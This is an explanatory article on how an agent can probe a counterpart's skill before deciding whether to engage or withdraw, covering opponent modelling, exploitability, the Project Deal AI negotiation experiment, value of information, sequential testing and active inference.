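# Probing an Adversary's Competence Before Deciding Whether to Engage or Abstain

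## What it means to test a counterpart before committing

Testing a counterpart before committing means taking a small, low-risk action to learn how capable another agent is before deciding whether to commit the main stake. The problem comes up in game theory, economics and computer security, and whenever a stranger proposes a bet or a deal. AI agents now face it too, as they buy, sell and play on people's behalf against other programs they know very little about.

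Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on a bicycle, and a stranger offers it a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The agent can engage by agreeing on a price and paying, withdraw and look for another seller, or ask about the tyres or offer $55 and see how the stranger responds. A contest presents the same choice. If the stranger proposes a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round, the agent can play, decline, or ask for ten rounds at a cent each before deciding.

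The *counterpart* is the other agent, human or machine, and is usually called the opponent in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A *probe* is a low-stakes action that the agent takes wholly or partly for what the response reveals. The $55 offer is partly a probe, since it is also an ordinary bid that the seller might accept. The *outside option* is what the agent gets if it withdraws, which is another bike at another price or, in the contest, a sure result of zero. A probe is worth making only if some possible response would change the agent's decision.

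The agent records what it learns in an *opponent model*, an estimate of how the counterpart acts in each situation, and updates it as it observes more. Albrecht and Stone's (2017) survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, uses a broader definition, in which a model predicts some property of interest of another agent, such as its actions, goals or beliefs. Under this definition, the same few observations may have to support quite different predictions.

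### Skill, intentions and private facts

Suppose the agent offers $55 and the seller repeats the price of $75. The seller may be a good bargainer who expects the buyer to raise the offer. That would be a fact about *skill*, or competence, which is how well a counterpart chooses and carries out its actions in the interaction at hand. The seller may not want to sell, or may want to take a deposit without selling, which would be a fact about intentions. Or a shop may already have offered the seller $70, leaving no reason to accept less. The refusal would then reflect a private fact, the seller's *reservation price*, which is the worst price a negotiator would accept over no deal.

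Each explanation calls for a different response. If the seller is a good bargainer with a low reservation price, the agent should hold its offer and wait. If the reservation price is $70, holding out at $55 wastes time, and the agent should pay a little more or leave. If the seller is after the deposit, the agent shouldn't buy at any price. An agent that mistakes bargaining skill for a high reservation price overpays. Mistaking dishonesty for clumsiness may be much worse, since a seller who muddles the payment details looks harmless.

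Bayes' rule describes how far a response should move the agent between such explanations. The agent multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how probable the actual response was under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a skilled seller, a dishonest one and one with a $70 floor would all have repeated the price with the same probability, the agent learns nothing from the refusal about which seller it faces. A question that the three would answer differently, such as whether the seller will hand over the bike before taking any money, is more informative.

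Judging an opponent's intent separately from its ability seems to help AI agents. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, played 50-round games against scripted opponents. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The other was the stag hunt, in which the best payoff requires both players to cooperate and a safe solo option pays less. A scripted opponent's chosen action succeeded only with a set probability, so its choice showed its intent, and whether the action succeeded showed its ability.

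Some of the agents rated their opponent every round on eight traits. Four concerned warmth, such as honesty and willingness to collaborate, and four concerned competence. The prompt defined ability only as carrying out intended actions, to counter the tendency to judge an uncooperative partner incompetent. The comparison agents reasoned step by step over the same history without writing any ratings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratings raised accuracy in identifying competent opponents from 0.69 to 0.89, and in identifying cooperative ones from 0.43 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Decisions also improved in the stag hunt, where the gap between the agent's payoff and the best possible one shrank from 65 percent to 15 percent.

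The advantage was larger when the evidence was less clear. With opponents that cooperated or succeeded 15 or 85 percent of the time, instead of never or always, the comparison agents' accuracy on competence in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 0.06, while the agents with ratings reached 0.71. But these opponents followed fixed probabilities and had no private facts to protect or reason to mislead anyone, which makes them considerably easier to read than a seller. The comparison agents also kept no ratings at all, so part of the gain might come from writing down any structured judgement rather than from separating warmth from competence.

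### Equilibrium and exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Skill is easiest to define in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain equals the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round, the loser pays the winner a dollar and a tie moves no money. In a two-player zero-sum game, an *equilibrium strategy* guarantees at least a certain expected result, the *game value*, against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this type has such a value. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each shape at random with probability one third, and the value is zero because a random throw wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent.

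The equilibrium strategy provides this guarantee, but it never profits from an opponent's mistakes in rock-paper-scissors. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who throws rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those counts reflect the opponent's real habits, always playing scissors wins 60 percent of the time and loses 25 percent, for an average gain of 35 cents a round, compared with zero for the equilibrium strategy.

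*Exploitability* puts a number on such weaknesses. It measures how much a strategy can lose, relative to the game value, against the opponent best suited to beat it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} v(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strategy, $v^*$ is the game value to the player using it, and $v(\sigma,\tau)$ is that player's expected result when the opponent uses strategy $\tau$. The minimum is the result against the most damaging opponent. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in games with hidden information, uses exploitability to measure the trade-off between safety and profit. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, while the paper-heavy opponent's is 35 cents a round.

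An agent that always plays scissors against the paper-heavy opponent raises its own exploitability to a dollar a round, because an opponent who notices can switch to rock. If the agent instead plays the equilibrium half the time and scissors the other half, it earns 17.5 cents a round from the paper-heavy opponent and risks at most 50 cents a round if the opponent adapts. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a stricter aim: to profit from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the game value in expectation.

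An agent that can play the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors will not lose on average to any opponent, however skilled. It never needs to withdraw, and it would probe only to find extra profit. The opponent's skill matters to the decision to withdraw once equilibrium play no longer guarantees breaking even, which happens easily. If a host charges each player five cents a round, equilibrium play loses five cents a round on average, and the contest is profitable only against someone exploitable. Jeary and Turrini note that players have only approximate equilibrium strategies in a game the size of no-limit poker. The agent's own play therefore has weaknesses that a strong opponent might find. In a trade, both sides can gain, but no strategy guarantees the buyer a fixed result, because the seller can always refuse.

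Even a player with a near-equilibrium strategy may choose differently if it knows the opponent is weak. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro had a tactic that won immediately at least half the time and otherwise left it three points of material down. This was probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but against a much weaker one it would have been safer to play on into a slightly worse endgame and win from there. Obscuro plays near-equilibrium chess by design, so it doesn't adjust to the opponent's strength. The same strategy occasionally loses in two moves to a line that a beginner could find by chance, so a single win over Obscuro is poor evidence of skill.

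### Updating on a few cheap rounds

The agent can use Bayes' rule to learn from the ten one-cent rounds. Suppose it considers two kinds of opponent equally likely, one who throws at random and one with the paper-heavy habits above. A single throw of paper is 1.8 times as probable from the paper-heavy player (60 percent against 33), so it moves the odds from even to 1.8 to 1 in favour of that player, a probability of about 64 percent. If the ten rounds bring three rocks, six papers and one scissors, the odds reach about 6.5 to 1, or 87 percent. The agent would now switch to scissors for the dollar rounds.

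The calculation can mislead an agent if the true explanation isn't on its list. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* also considers an opponent who throws rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeats the cycle. Each throw makes up a third of the total, as it would for a random player, so an agent that weighs only the two explanations above will settle on "random" and expect to break even. An agent that also considers cycles wins every round once it spots the pattern. People are rarely this regular, but they aren't random either. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) points out that competitive rock-paper-scissors players have habits that show up in records of past matches, and that they sometimes reveal their next throw through unconscious physical tells.

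An opponent could also throw too much paper on purpose while the stakes are a cent, and have rock ready for the first dollar.

### What a skill gap costs: Project Deal

Nobody can write down the equilibrium for haggling in ordinary English over a second-hand bike, so how much someone loses by facing a better bargainer has to be measured by experiment. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, gives an unusually direct estimate. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long classified market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. An AI agent with a $100 budget then represented each person in the company's Slack channels. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

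Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was "real", meaning people exchanged the goods afterwards. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The skill gap affected prices for both sellers and buyers. Comparing sales of the same item across runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. In the two mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The folding bike in the opening example, which was sold in this market, went for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and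 $38 with Haiku, between the same buyer and seller.

How hard the agents tried to bargain mattered much less. Some people had told their agents to lowball and negotiate aggressively, but Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. A counterpart's tough manner may therefore be a poor guide to its skill.

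People who got the worse deals mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant balanced and each end meant unfair to one side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other; 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but it suggests that waiting to see whether a deal feels bad is a poor way to find out that the counterpart was stronger.

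The dollar figures are best treated as rough, because this was a pilot in which volunteers from one company traded among colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or adversarial. In the mixed runs, Anthropic randomised which model each person got but not who dealt with whom, and it notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. The direction of the effect looks more reliable. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun, Nian et al., 2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers in simulated haggling. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

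None of the 69 people could probe a counterpart or turn one away. Anthropic allowed no human intervention once trading began, and it kept the difference between the runs secret until after the survey. The agents chose which listings to answer and could learn something from any counteroffer, but they had no stage for assessing the other side before bargaining and no way to look up which model was behind a listing. Haiku agents facing Opus simply bargained and, on average, got worse deals.

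### The steps of the task

An agent that can test its counterpart has to choose a probe and decide when further probing is no longer worthwhile. It then has to estimate skill from the counterpart's results, moves, or answers to test questions. The methods depend on the setting. In poker, the agent can calculate how much it risks with a probing bet. In a negotiation, it has to use offers and questions to distinguish a skilled bargainer from one with a firm reservation price. In computer security, a probe may touch a system that belongs to someone else.

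The agent then has to adjust its estimate for two complications that are mostly hidden in rock-paper-scissors. The counterpart may be faking weakness or strength, and it may mistake the probe for a trick or an attack and respond accordingly. The agent needs to allow for both before it can sensibly compare what it expects from engaging with its outside option and decide whether to withdraw.

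## Choosing a probe and knowing when to stop

A probe takes money or time, so an agent has to judge beforehand how much the answer would be worth, and decide when to stop probing. Suppose a stranger offers an agent one game for real money, and the agent thinks the stranger is as likely to be a weak player as a strong one. If the agent plays, it wins 10 dollars on average against a weak player and loses 14 on average against a strong one, while withdrawing pays nothing. For 50 cents, the agent can first give the stranger a practice problem like those in the game. Weak players get it wrong 60 percent of the time and strong players 20 percent.

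Without a probe, engaging has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14 = −2 dollars, so the agent withdraws. Engaging would break even if the probability of a weak player were 14/24, or about 58 percent. A probe can help only if some answer would raise the probability above that level.

### What one answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to decide after seeing the evidence instead of before. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the idea from Ronald Howard, who in 1966 asked how much a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant settle the uncertainty. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already dealt in 1961 with evidence that is informative but imperfect, such as a practice problem. In symbols:

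$$\text{value of information} = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid o]\;-\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Here $o$ is a possible observation, $a$ an action and $R(a)$ its payoff. The first term is the average payoff if the agent picks its best action after each observation, and the second is the payoff of the best action it could pick now. Before costs, the difference can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

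In the example, the stranger gets the problem wrong 40 percent of the time overall. By Bayes' rule, an error raises the probability of a weak player from 50 to 75 percent, and engaging then earns 4 dollars on average. A correct answer lowers the probability to 33 percent, and the agent withdraws because engaging would lose 6 dollars on average. Since the agent engages only after an error, it averages 1.6 dollars overall, or 1.1 after paying for the probe.

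Knowing the stranger's type for certain would let the agent engage only with weak players, which is worth 5 dollars on average. No test can be worth more than that.

Extra testing can lower the agent's earnings. If the agent commits to two practice problems at the start, it engages if the player makes at least one error, and earns 1.68 dollars on average before costs. The second problem adds only 8 cents to that average and costs 50, so the net result falls to 0.68 dollars. The second answer changes the decision only when an error follows a correct answer, because the agent engages after an error on the first problem regardless. Even then, the probability that the player is weak is 60 percent, barely past the break-even point.

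The agent does better with a best-of-three test that it can end early. It engages as soon as the stranger has made two errors and withdraws as soon as the stranger has given two correct answers. It sets 2.4 problems on average and earns an average of $2.51 before costs, or about $1.31 after them. If it always set all three problems, it would make the same decisions but net only $1.01.

### Looking several probes ahead

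The best-of-three rule is the best the agent can do with at most three probes. *Backward induction* shows this by starting from the last probe and working back. Suppose the stranger has made one error and given one correct answer, so the probability of a weak player is 60 percent, and the agent has one probe left. If the agent probes, an error (44 percent likely) raises the probability to 82 percent, where engaging is worth 5.64, and a correct answer leads the agent to withdraw. Probing is therefore worth 0.44 × 5.64 − 0.50, or 1.98, compared with 0.40 for engaging now.

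The agent can now work out what to do after its first probe, with two left. After an error, engaging is worth 4 dollars. If the agent probes again, half the time it reaches 90 percent, where engaging is worth 7.6, and half the time it reaches the 60 percent position, already found to be worth 1.98. That makes probing worth 4.29 after its cost, so the agent probes. After a correct answer, withdrawing is worth nothing, while probing reaches the 60 percent position a third of the time and is worth 0.16 after its cost, so the agent probes again. Across both cases, the whole test is worth 1.31.

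An agent that looks only one step ahead would never find this rule. After a first error, it compares engaging now (4 dollars) with setting one more problem and then deciding (3.5), and engages. After a correct answer, one more problem followed by a decision would lose 37 cents, so it withdraws. It always stops after the first probe and nets 1.1. The second probe looks worthless to it because much of that probe's use lies in making a third one worthwhile. The cap on the number of probes has the same effect:

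| Most probes allowed | Expected net result (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.49 |
| No limit | about 1.52 |

With no limit on the number of probes, the best rule is to keep probing while the probability of a weak player is between roughly 26 and 82 percent, to engage above that range and to withdraw below it. The one-step agent would probe only between 37.5 and 70 percent. Under the best rule, the agent engages if the first two answers are both wrong and withdraws if both are correct. Two errors out of three bring the probability to just under 82 percent, where probing once more beats engaging by only about three cents.

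These results depend on the accuracy of the 60 and 20 percent error rates. If strong players are unfamiliar with this kind of problem and miss it 40 percent of the time, an agent that engages after a single error loses $0.30 on average instead of gaining $1.10. It would lose far more against a strong player who errs on purpose. The probes also have to provide independent evidence. Someone who misses a problem will probably miss it again a minute later, so setting the same problem three times is closer to one probe than to three.

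### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a similar stopping rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, during the Second World War so that inspectors could accept or reject a batch of goods without having to test a fixed number of items. The test compares two hypotheses by keeping a running ratio of how probable the observations are under each. In the example, an error is three times as probable from a weak player as from a strong one (60 percent against 20), so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A correct answer is half as probable (40 percent against 80), so it halves the ratio. The tester stops when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one.

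Wald set the limits from the error rates that the tester will accept. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of engaging with a strong player and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of turning away a weak one, the limits are approximately

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

If both error rates are set at 10 percent, the limits are 9 and 1/9, so the agent engages after the adversary makes two straight errors or withdraws after it gives four straight correct answers. Mixed results take longer. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

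The best rule in the example is also a test of this type, but with limits of about 4.6 and 0.35, which follow from the payoffs and the cost of a probe. By Wald's approximations, the test with 10 percent error rates takes about five probes on average and nets roughly 1.3 dollars, compared with 1.52 for the best rule. An agent that uses conventional error rates will often probe too much, as in this example, or too little when the stakes are large.

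The test is less reliable when neither hypothesis is right. If a middling player errs about 39 percent of the time, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the test can run for a long time and then settle on "weak" or "strong" more or less by luck. This is a reason to cap the number of probes, even though the table above shows no benefit from a cap. Poker is harder to test because each result is an amount of money, not simply an error or a correct answer. A related tool, the confidence sequence, suits that case better.

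### One unknown arm and one known one

In the example, the agent tests first and commits once. If it can play the same counterpart many times, each game gives it both a payoff and information about the counterpart. The agent then faces a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses repeatedly among arms whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Here the counterpart is an unknown arm, and the outside option is an arm with a known payoff. Taking the outside option gives the agent no new information, so once it has good reason to switch, it has no reason to switch back as long as the stakes stay the same. The agent only has to decide when to stop playing the counterpart, which is again a stopping problem.

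Suppose the stranger offers two games instead of one, and the first game reveals which type the stranger is. The first game then serves as a probe that costs the agent 2 dollars on average, but half the time it reveals a type against which the second game is worth 10 dollars. Together the games are worth 3 dollars, so the agent should accept a stranger it would have turned down for a single game.

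John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an agent facing many such arms needs only one number for each, the guaranteed payment per round that would be as attractive as trying the arm. If there is a 90 percent chance of another game after each one, that number for the stranger is about 7.8 dollars. The agent should therefore try the stranger even when it could have a sure 7 dollars a game instead, because a weak player would keep paying 10 and a strong one would cost 14 only once. If the chance of another game is only 50 percent, the number drops to 2. Both numbers assume that the stranger, like a slot machine, doesn't change when someone plays it, but a counterpart may change.

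### The active inference account

Active inference counts learning about a counterpart as valuable in itself and adds that value to the value of winning. In its plain sense, the term means acting in order to learn. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), for example, robots act so that people reveal their goals. The paper tests this with a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, in which the seeker knows the routes the hider might take but has to infer the actual one from partial camera views. The seeker infers the hider's strategy but not its skill.

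The formal theory comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his collaborators proposed that perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity, called *free energy*. The agent starts with a *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden facts produce what it observes. In the example, the hidden fact $s$ is whether the stranger is weak or strong, and the observation $o$ is the answer to the practice problem. The model consists of the even starting odds and the error rates of 60 and 20 percent. In a longer interaction, the model would also cover how the hidden facts change after each action.

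*Variational free energy* scores a belief $Q$ against what the agent has just observed:

$$F(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\log Q(s) - \log P(o,s)\big]$$

Lower free energy is better. Suppose the stranger makes an error. If the agent keeps its 50–50 belief, the free energy is 1.53 bits. If it moves to a 75 percent belief that the stranger is weak, the free energy falls to its minimum, 1.32 bits. Minimising free energy therefore gives the same answer as Bayes' rule in a problem this small. In larger problems, where the agent can't do the exact calculation, it minimises free energy over a restricted family of beliefs.

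Free energy concerns observations that the agent already has. To choose an action, the agent uses *expected free energy*, which it calculates over the observations that the action might produce. The usual form, which Wei gives, is

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\Big]}_{\text{information gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\big[\log \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}}$$

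The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief, so the first part rewards actions that should teach the agent something. The second part rewards actions that should lead to outcomes the agent prefers, which are those with high probability under the distribution $\tilde P(o)$. The agent picks the action with the lowest total.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) splits the total differently, into risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Risk is the distance between the states the agent expects to reach and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be in the expected states. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about the model itself, for example about how often strong players miss this kind of problem.

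Nuijten and colleagues also distinguish a plan, which fixes the actions in advance, from a policy, which lets each action depend on the current state. In the example, committing to two practice problems is part of a plan and nets 0.68, while stopping as soon as the answers agree is a policy and nets 1.31. One of their tests is a T-shaped maze where the agent can probe by visiting a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward. They found that their information terms were enough to produce this probing. Inference over policies also did better than inference over plans when actions had uncertain results.

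### The same bits at different stakes

Before probing with one practice problem, the agent considers the adversary's two possible types equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. An error leaves 0.81 bits and a correct answer leaves 0.92. Weighting these by how likely each answer is, the agent expects to have 0.88 bits left, so the expected information gain is about 0.12 bits.

Suppose that a strong player would win 40 dollars instead of 14. The probe still yields 0.12 bits, because the payoffs play no part in that calculation, but it is no longer worth buying on its own. The break-even probability rises from 58 to 80 percent, and an error raises the probability that the opponent is weak only to 75 percent. The agent would therefore withdraw after either answer and lose the 50 cents it paid for the probe. A longer test still helps, because a second error would raise the probability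 to 90 percent, where engaging is worth 5 dollars. If the agent sets the second problem only after an error on the first, it gains about 30 cents on average after paying for the probes.

### Active inference agents in strategic games

Researchers have tested active inference agents mainly in games about cooperation, where the question is whether the counterpart means well. In an early model, Demekas and colleagues had two agents learn over repeated rounds how the opponent responds, and derived the conditions under which the pair settles into cooperation (*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2023). Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré gave each agent separate beliefs about the internal state of every other agent (*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, 2024). Their agents infer how inclined the others are to cooperate or defect.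 In games such as Chicken and the stag hunt, where more than one outcome is stable, they found that each agent can minimise its own expected free energy without the group doing so.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) comes closest to the problem of skill. It used a prisoner's dilemma in which a player's intended move flips with a fixed probability, so a defection may be hostile or a slip. One agent treated the opponent's intention as hidden and the visible move as evidence about it. A comparison agent, based on the 2023 model, took moves at face value. Each played 5,000 rounds, repeated 30 times, at error rates from 0 to 25 percent. The opponents were a copy of the agent, Tit-for-Tat (which repeats the other player's last move) and Win-Stay Lose-Shift (which changes its move after a bad result).

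Against Tit-for-Tat, the agent that inferred intentions followed something much like a probe-and-commit sequence. At an error rate of 10 percent, the information term favoured cooperating between about rounds 15 and 25, because cooperating taught the agent more about how the opponent responds than defecting did. The agent's probability of cooperating rose to about 0.9, the information term fell back to zero, and the agent kept cooperating for the payoffs alone. The comparison agent couldn't tell slips from intentions, so it never resolved its uncertainty or settled in the same way.

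Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage against Tit-for-Tat, though it looks small in points. In their tuning runs, the two chosen configurations scored within about 0.05 points a round of each other at every error rate, where mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1. Both agents learned to exploit Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but the forgiving agent learned more slowly and scored slightly lower.

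When two copies of the intention-inferring agent played each other, they kept cooperating at low error rates, but between 10 and 15 percent cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds. The agents could still tell a mistake from hostility. An agent planning over five rounds forgave up to two defections, and at a 15 percent error rate a cooperative opponent stayed within that limit 97 percent of the time, while a hostile one did so less than 3 percent of the time. But after seeing the other retaliate, each agent lowered its estimate of the chance that the other would stay cooperative for five rounds from 61 to 26 percent. Each was right about the other, and retaliation led to more retaliation. A test that works well against a fixed opponent may therefore fail against one running the same test.

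The probability of a slip measures skill, and Abdurahman and colleagues' agents had to infer this kind of quantity. Mahadew and Shock instead gave their agent the true error rate and had it infer only the intention, leaving estimating both together for future work.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), agents playing a prisoner's dilemma without slips estimated four traits of their partner: its bias towards cooperating, how strongly it reciprocates, how much it cares about the other player's payoff, and its *precision*, meaning how consistently it picks the action it favours. Precision is the closest of the four to skill, although a player can consistently pick a poor move. The information term rewarded agents only for learning how much the partner cares about the other player's payoff.

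Knowing the partner better made little difference to cooperation. Over 100 rounds, two purely self-interested agents never cooperated with each other, with or without the estimates. Two agents that gave the partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95 percent of rounds. When one of these met a self-interested agent, it kept cooperating and earned 4.99 points a round less than its partner, close to the largest possible gap of 5. Its estimates could track a partner like this, but an accurate estimate is useful only if it can change what the agent does, and here the agent's concern for the partner was fixed and the game had no way to withdraw.

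The size of the probe also matters in trust games. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), an agent decides how much to invest with each of four partners whose type and current attitude are hidden. A larger investment gives stronger evidence about whether the partner will cooperate and makes the partner more trusting, while a small or withheld investment damages trust. The partners are scripted, and the agent infers their type and attitude but not their skill. If real counterparts react this way, a small probe risks less but may also give the agent weaker evidence and make the partner less trusting.

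Some of the work is purely theoretical. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proves that groups of agents minimising free energy under limited information settle at approximate equilibria of a game. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a workshop paper, defines new equilibrium concepts for such agents. Neither paper is about estimating a particular opponent's competence. The mathematics allows an agent to do this, as the weak-or-strong example shows, but experiments so far have mostly been about intentions.

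### The price of a bit

The case for active inference is that one formula covers both earning rewards and gaining information, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to explore. Experiments that remove the information terms suggest that these terms help. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), agents had to discover a hidden rule from a series of cues. Without the term for learning which rule was correct, they still had two plausible rules left after 32 trials. With only the term for learning about the current state, the two rules remained equally plausible. Mahadew and Shock ran a similar test. With the information terms, their agent and Tit-for-Tat cooperated in about 70 percent of rounds at an error rate of 10 percent. Without them, neither of their agents exceeded 20 percent.

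The baseline agents in these comparisons lacked some or all of their built-in reward for exploring. A reward-maximising agent that plans over its own future beliefs explores without such a reward, as backward induction did in the example, where every probe's expected gain in dollars covered its cost. Wei shows that the information term compensates for a limitation of standard expected free energy, which scores a fixed sequence of actions as though the agent would learn nothing along the way. Such a planner counts a practice problem only as a loss of 50 cents, and the information term offsets part of that loss.

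Wei proves that adding the term tightens the bound on how far the planner falls short of the best possible agent, assuming that every action yields at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information. Wei calls this condition conservative. A counterpart with two possible types can reveal at most one bit in total, so the proof doesn't cover the weak-or-strong example.

The main objection is that the agent can pay for useless information, because comparing bits with money requires an exchange rate. Suppose an agent scores the practice problem on its own, as 0.12 bits minus 50 cents. If it values a bit at 1 dollar, it skips the probe even at the original stakes, where the probe nets 1.1 dollars. If it values a bit at 5 dollars, it takes the probe at both stakes, even though one answer can't change its decision when a strong player wins 40. A bit from this probe was worth about 13 dollars at the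 original stakes and nothing at the others, so no fixed price works for both.

In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove a general version of this for agents that repeatedly face the same short decision problem with no opponent. The likely error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, while the information gain from one more observation shrinks in proportion to the number itself. After 100 observations, the likely error is about a tenth of what it was after one, but the information gain is about a hundredth. An agent that gives information a constant weight therefore stops exploring too soon. In a four-state problem they construct, such an agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action.

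One can fix the agent by using the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards. The agent then explores enough, but its guarantee is still no better than that of standard methods that explore according to how uncertain an action's value is. The usual formula also rewards the agent for reaching states it can't predict. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this reward can keep an agent choosing badly indefinitely, even if it knows exactly how the environment works. The equivalent for an agent testing strangers would be to prefer erratic ones.

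Defenders of active inference reply that the same formula includes preferences, which limit information-seeking. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes these preferences as constraints that make the agent look for information only through courses of action it expects to lead to outcomes it prefers. Wei shows that if the preferences are proportional to $\exp(\lambda R)$, where $R$ is the reward, the information term has a weight of $1/\lambda$, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the agent pursue reward alone. Friston and colleagues point out in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) that the same formula without any preferences gives pure information-seeking.

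The reply is correct about the formula, but it doesn't give the value of $\lambda$. Its answer also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, in the limit of sharp preferences, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not beyond, while the recursive version from *Sophisticated Inference* does so over any finite number of steps. The recursive agent anticipates its own future beliefs, so it would see that one practice problem can't justify a game against someone who might win 40 dollars, but that two might. Its expected payoffs then already include the value of learning. Wei notes that the extra information term separates this agent from the ideal one, and the term matters less as $\lambda$ grows. An agent that knows its payoffs and can do the calculation seems better off with plain backward induction.

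Kandemir and Çelikok do find a setting in which information gain has an advantage. When the rewards change from round to round and depend on what the agent has already done, methods that explore according to one particular reward can permanently abandon the best action. Information gain doesn't depend on the reward, so the repaired agent keeps its guarantee whatever the rewards are. A trading agent may be in a similar position if it meets the same counterparts repeatedly and doesn't know what it will be buying or how much will be at stake. What it learns about a counterpart's error rate will be useful at any stakes, though this goes beyond the paper's result, which doesn't involve counterparts.

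## Measuring skill from results, moves and test questions

In the practice-problem example, the agent knew in advance that weak players err 60 percent of the time and strong players 20 percent. With a real stranger, it has to estimate skill from game results, individual moves, or answers to questions it picks. Results are usually the easiest to collect, but each one provides very little information about skill.

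### How slowly results reveal skill

Suppose the agent skips the practice problems and plays the stranger for money, winning an average of 10 dollars a game from a weak player and losing an average of 14 to a strong one. If luck gives each result a standard deviation of 100 dollars, Wald's sequential test needs about 60 games to reach error rates of 10 percent, compared with about five practice problems. Against a strong player, the agent would lose more than 800 dollars over those 60 games, and probing was meant to avoid such losses.

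In poker, the edges are usually smaller relative to the luck. Players measure results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per 100 hands. Take a player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, in a game with a standard deviation of 100. After $n$ blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of the average is $100/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual 95 percent standard, an edge is detectable when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so

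$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 100}{5}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}537 \text{ blocks, or about } 154{,}000 \text{ hands.}$$

Even this sample would detect the edge only half the time, because the measured average falls below 5 as often as above it. Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent takes about 314,000 hands.

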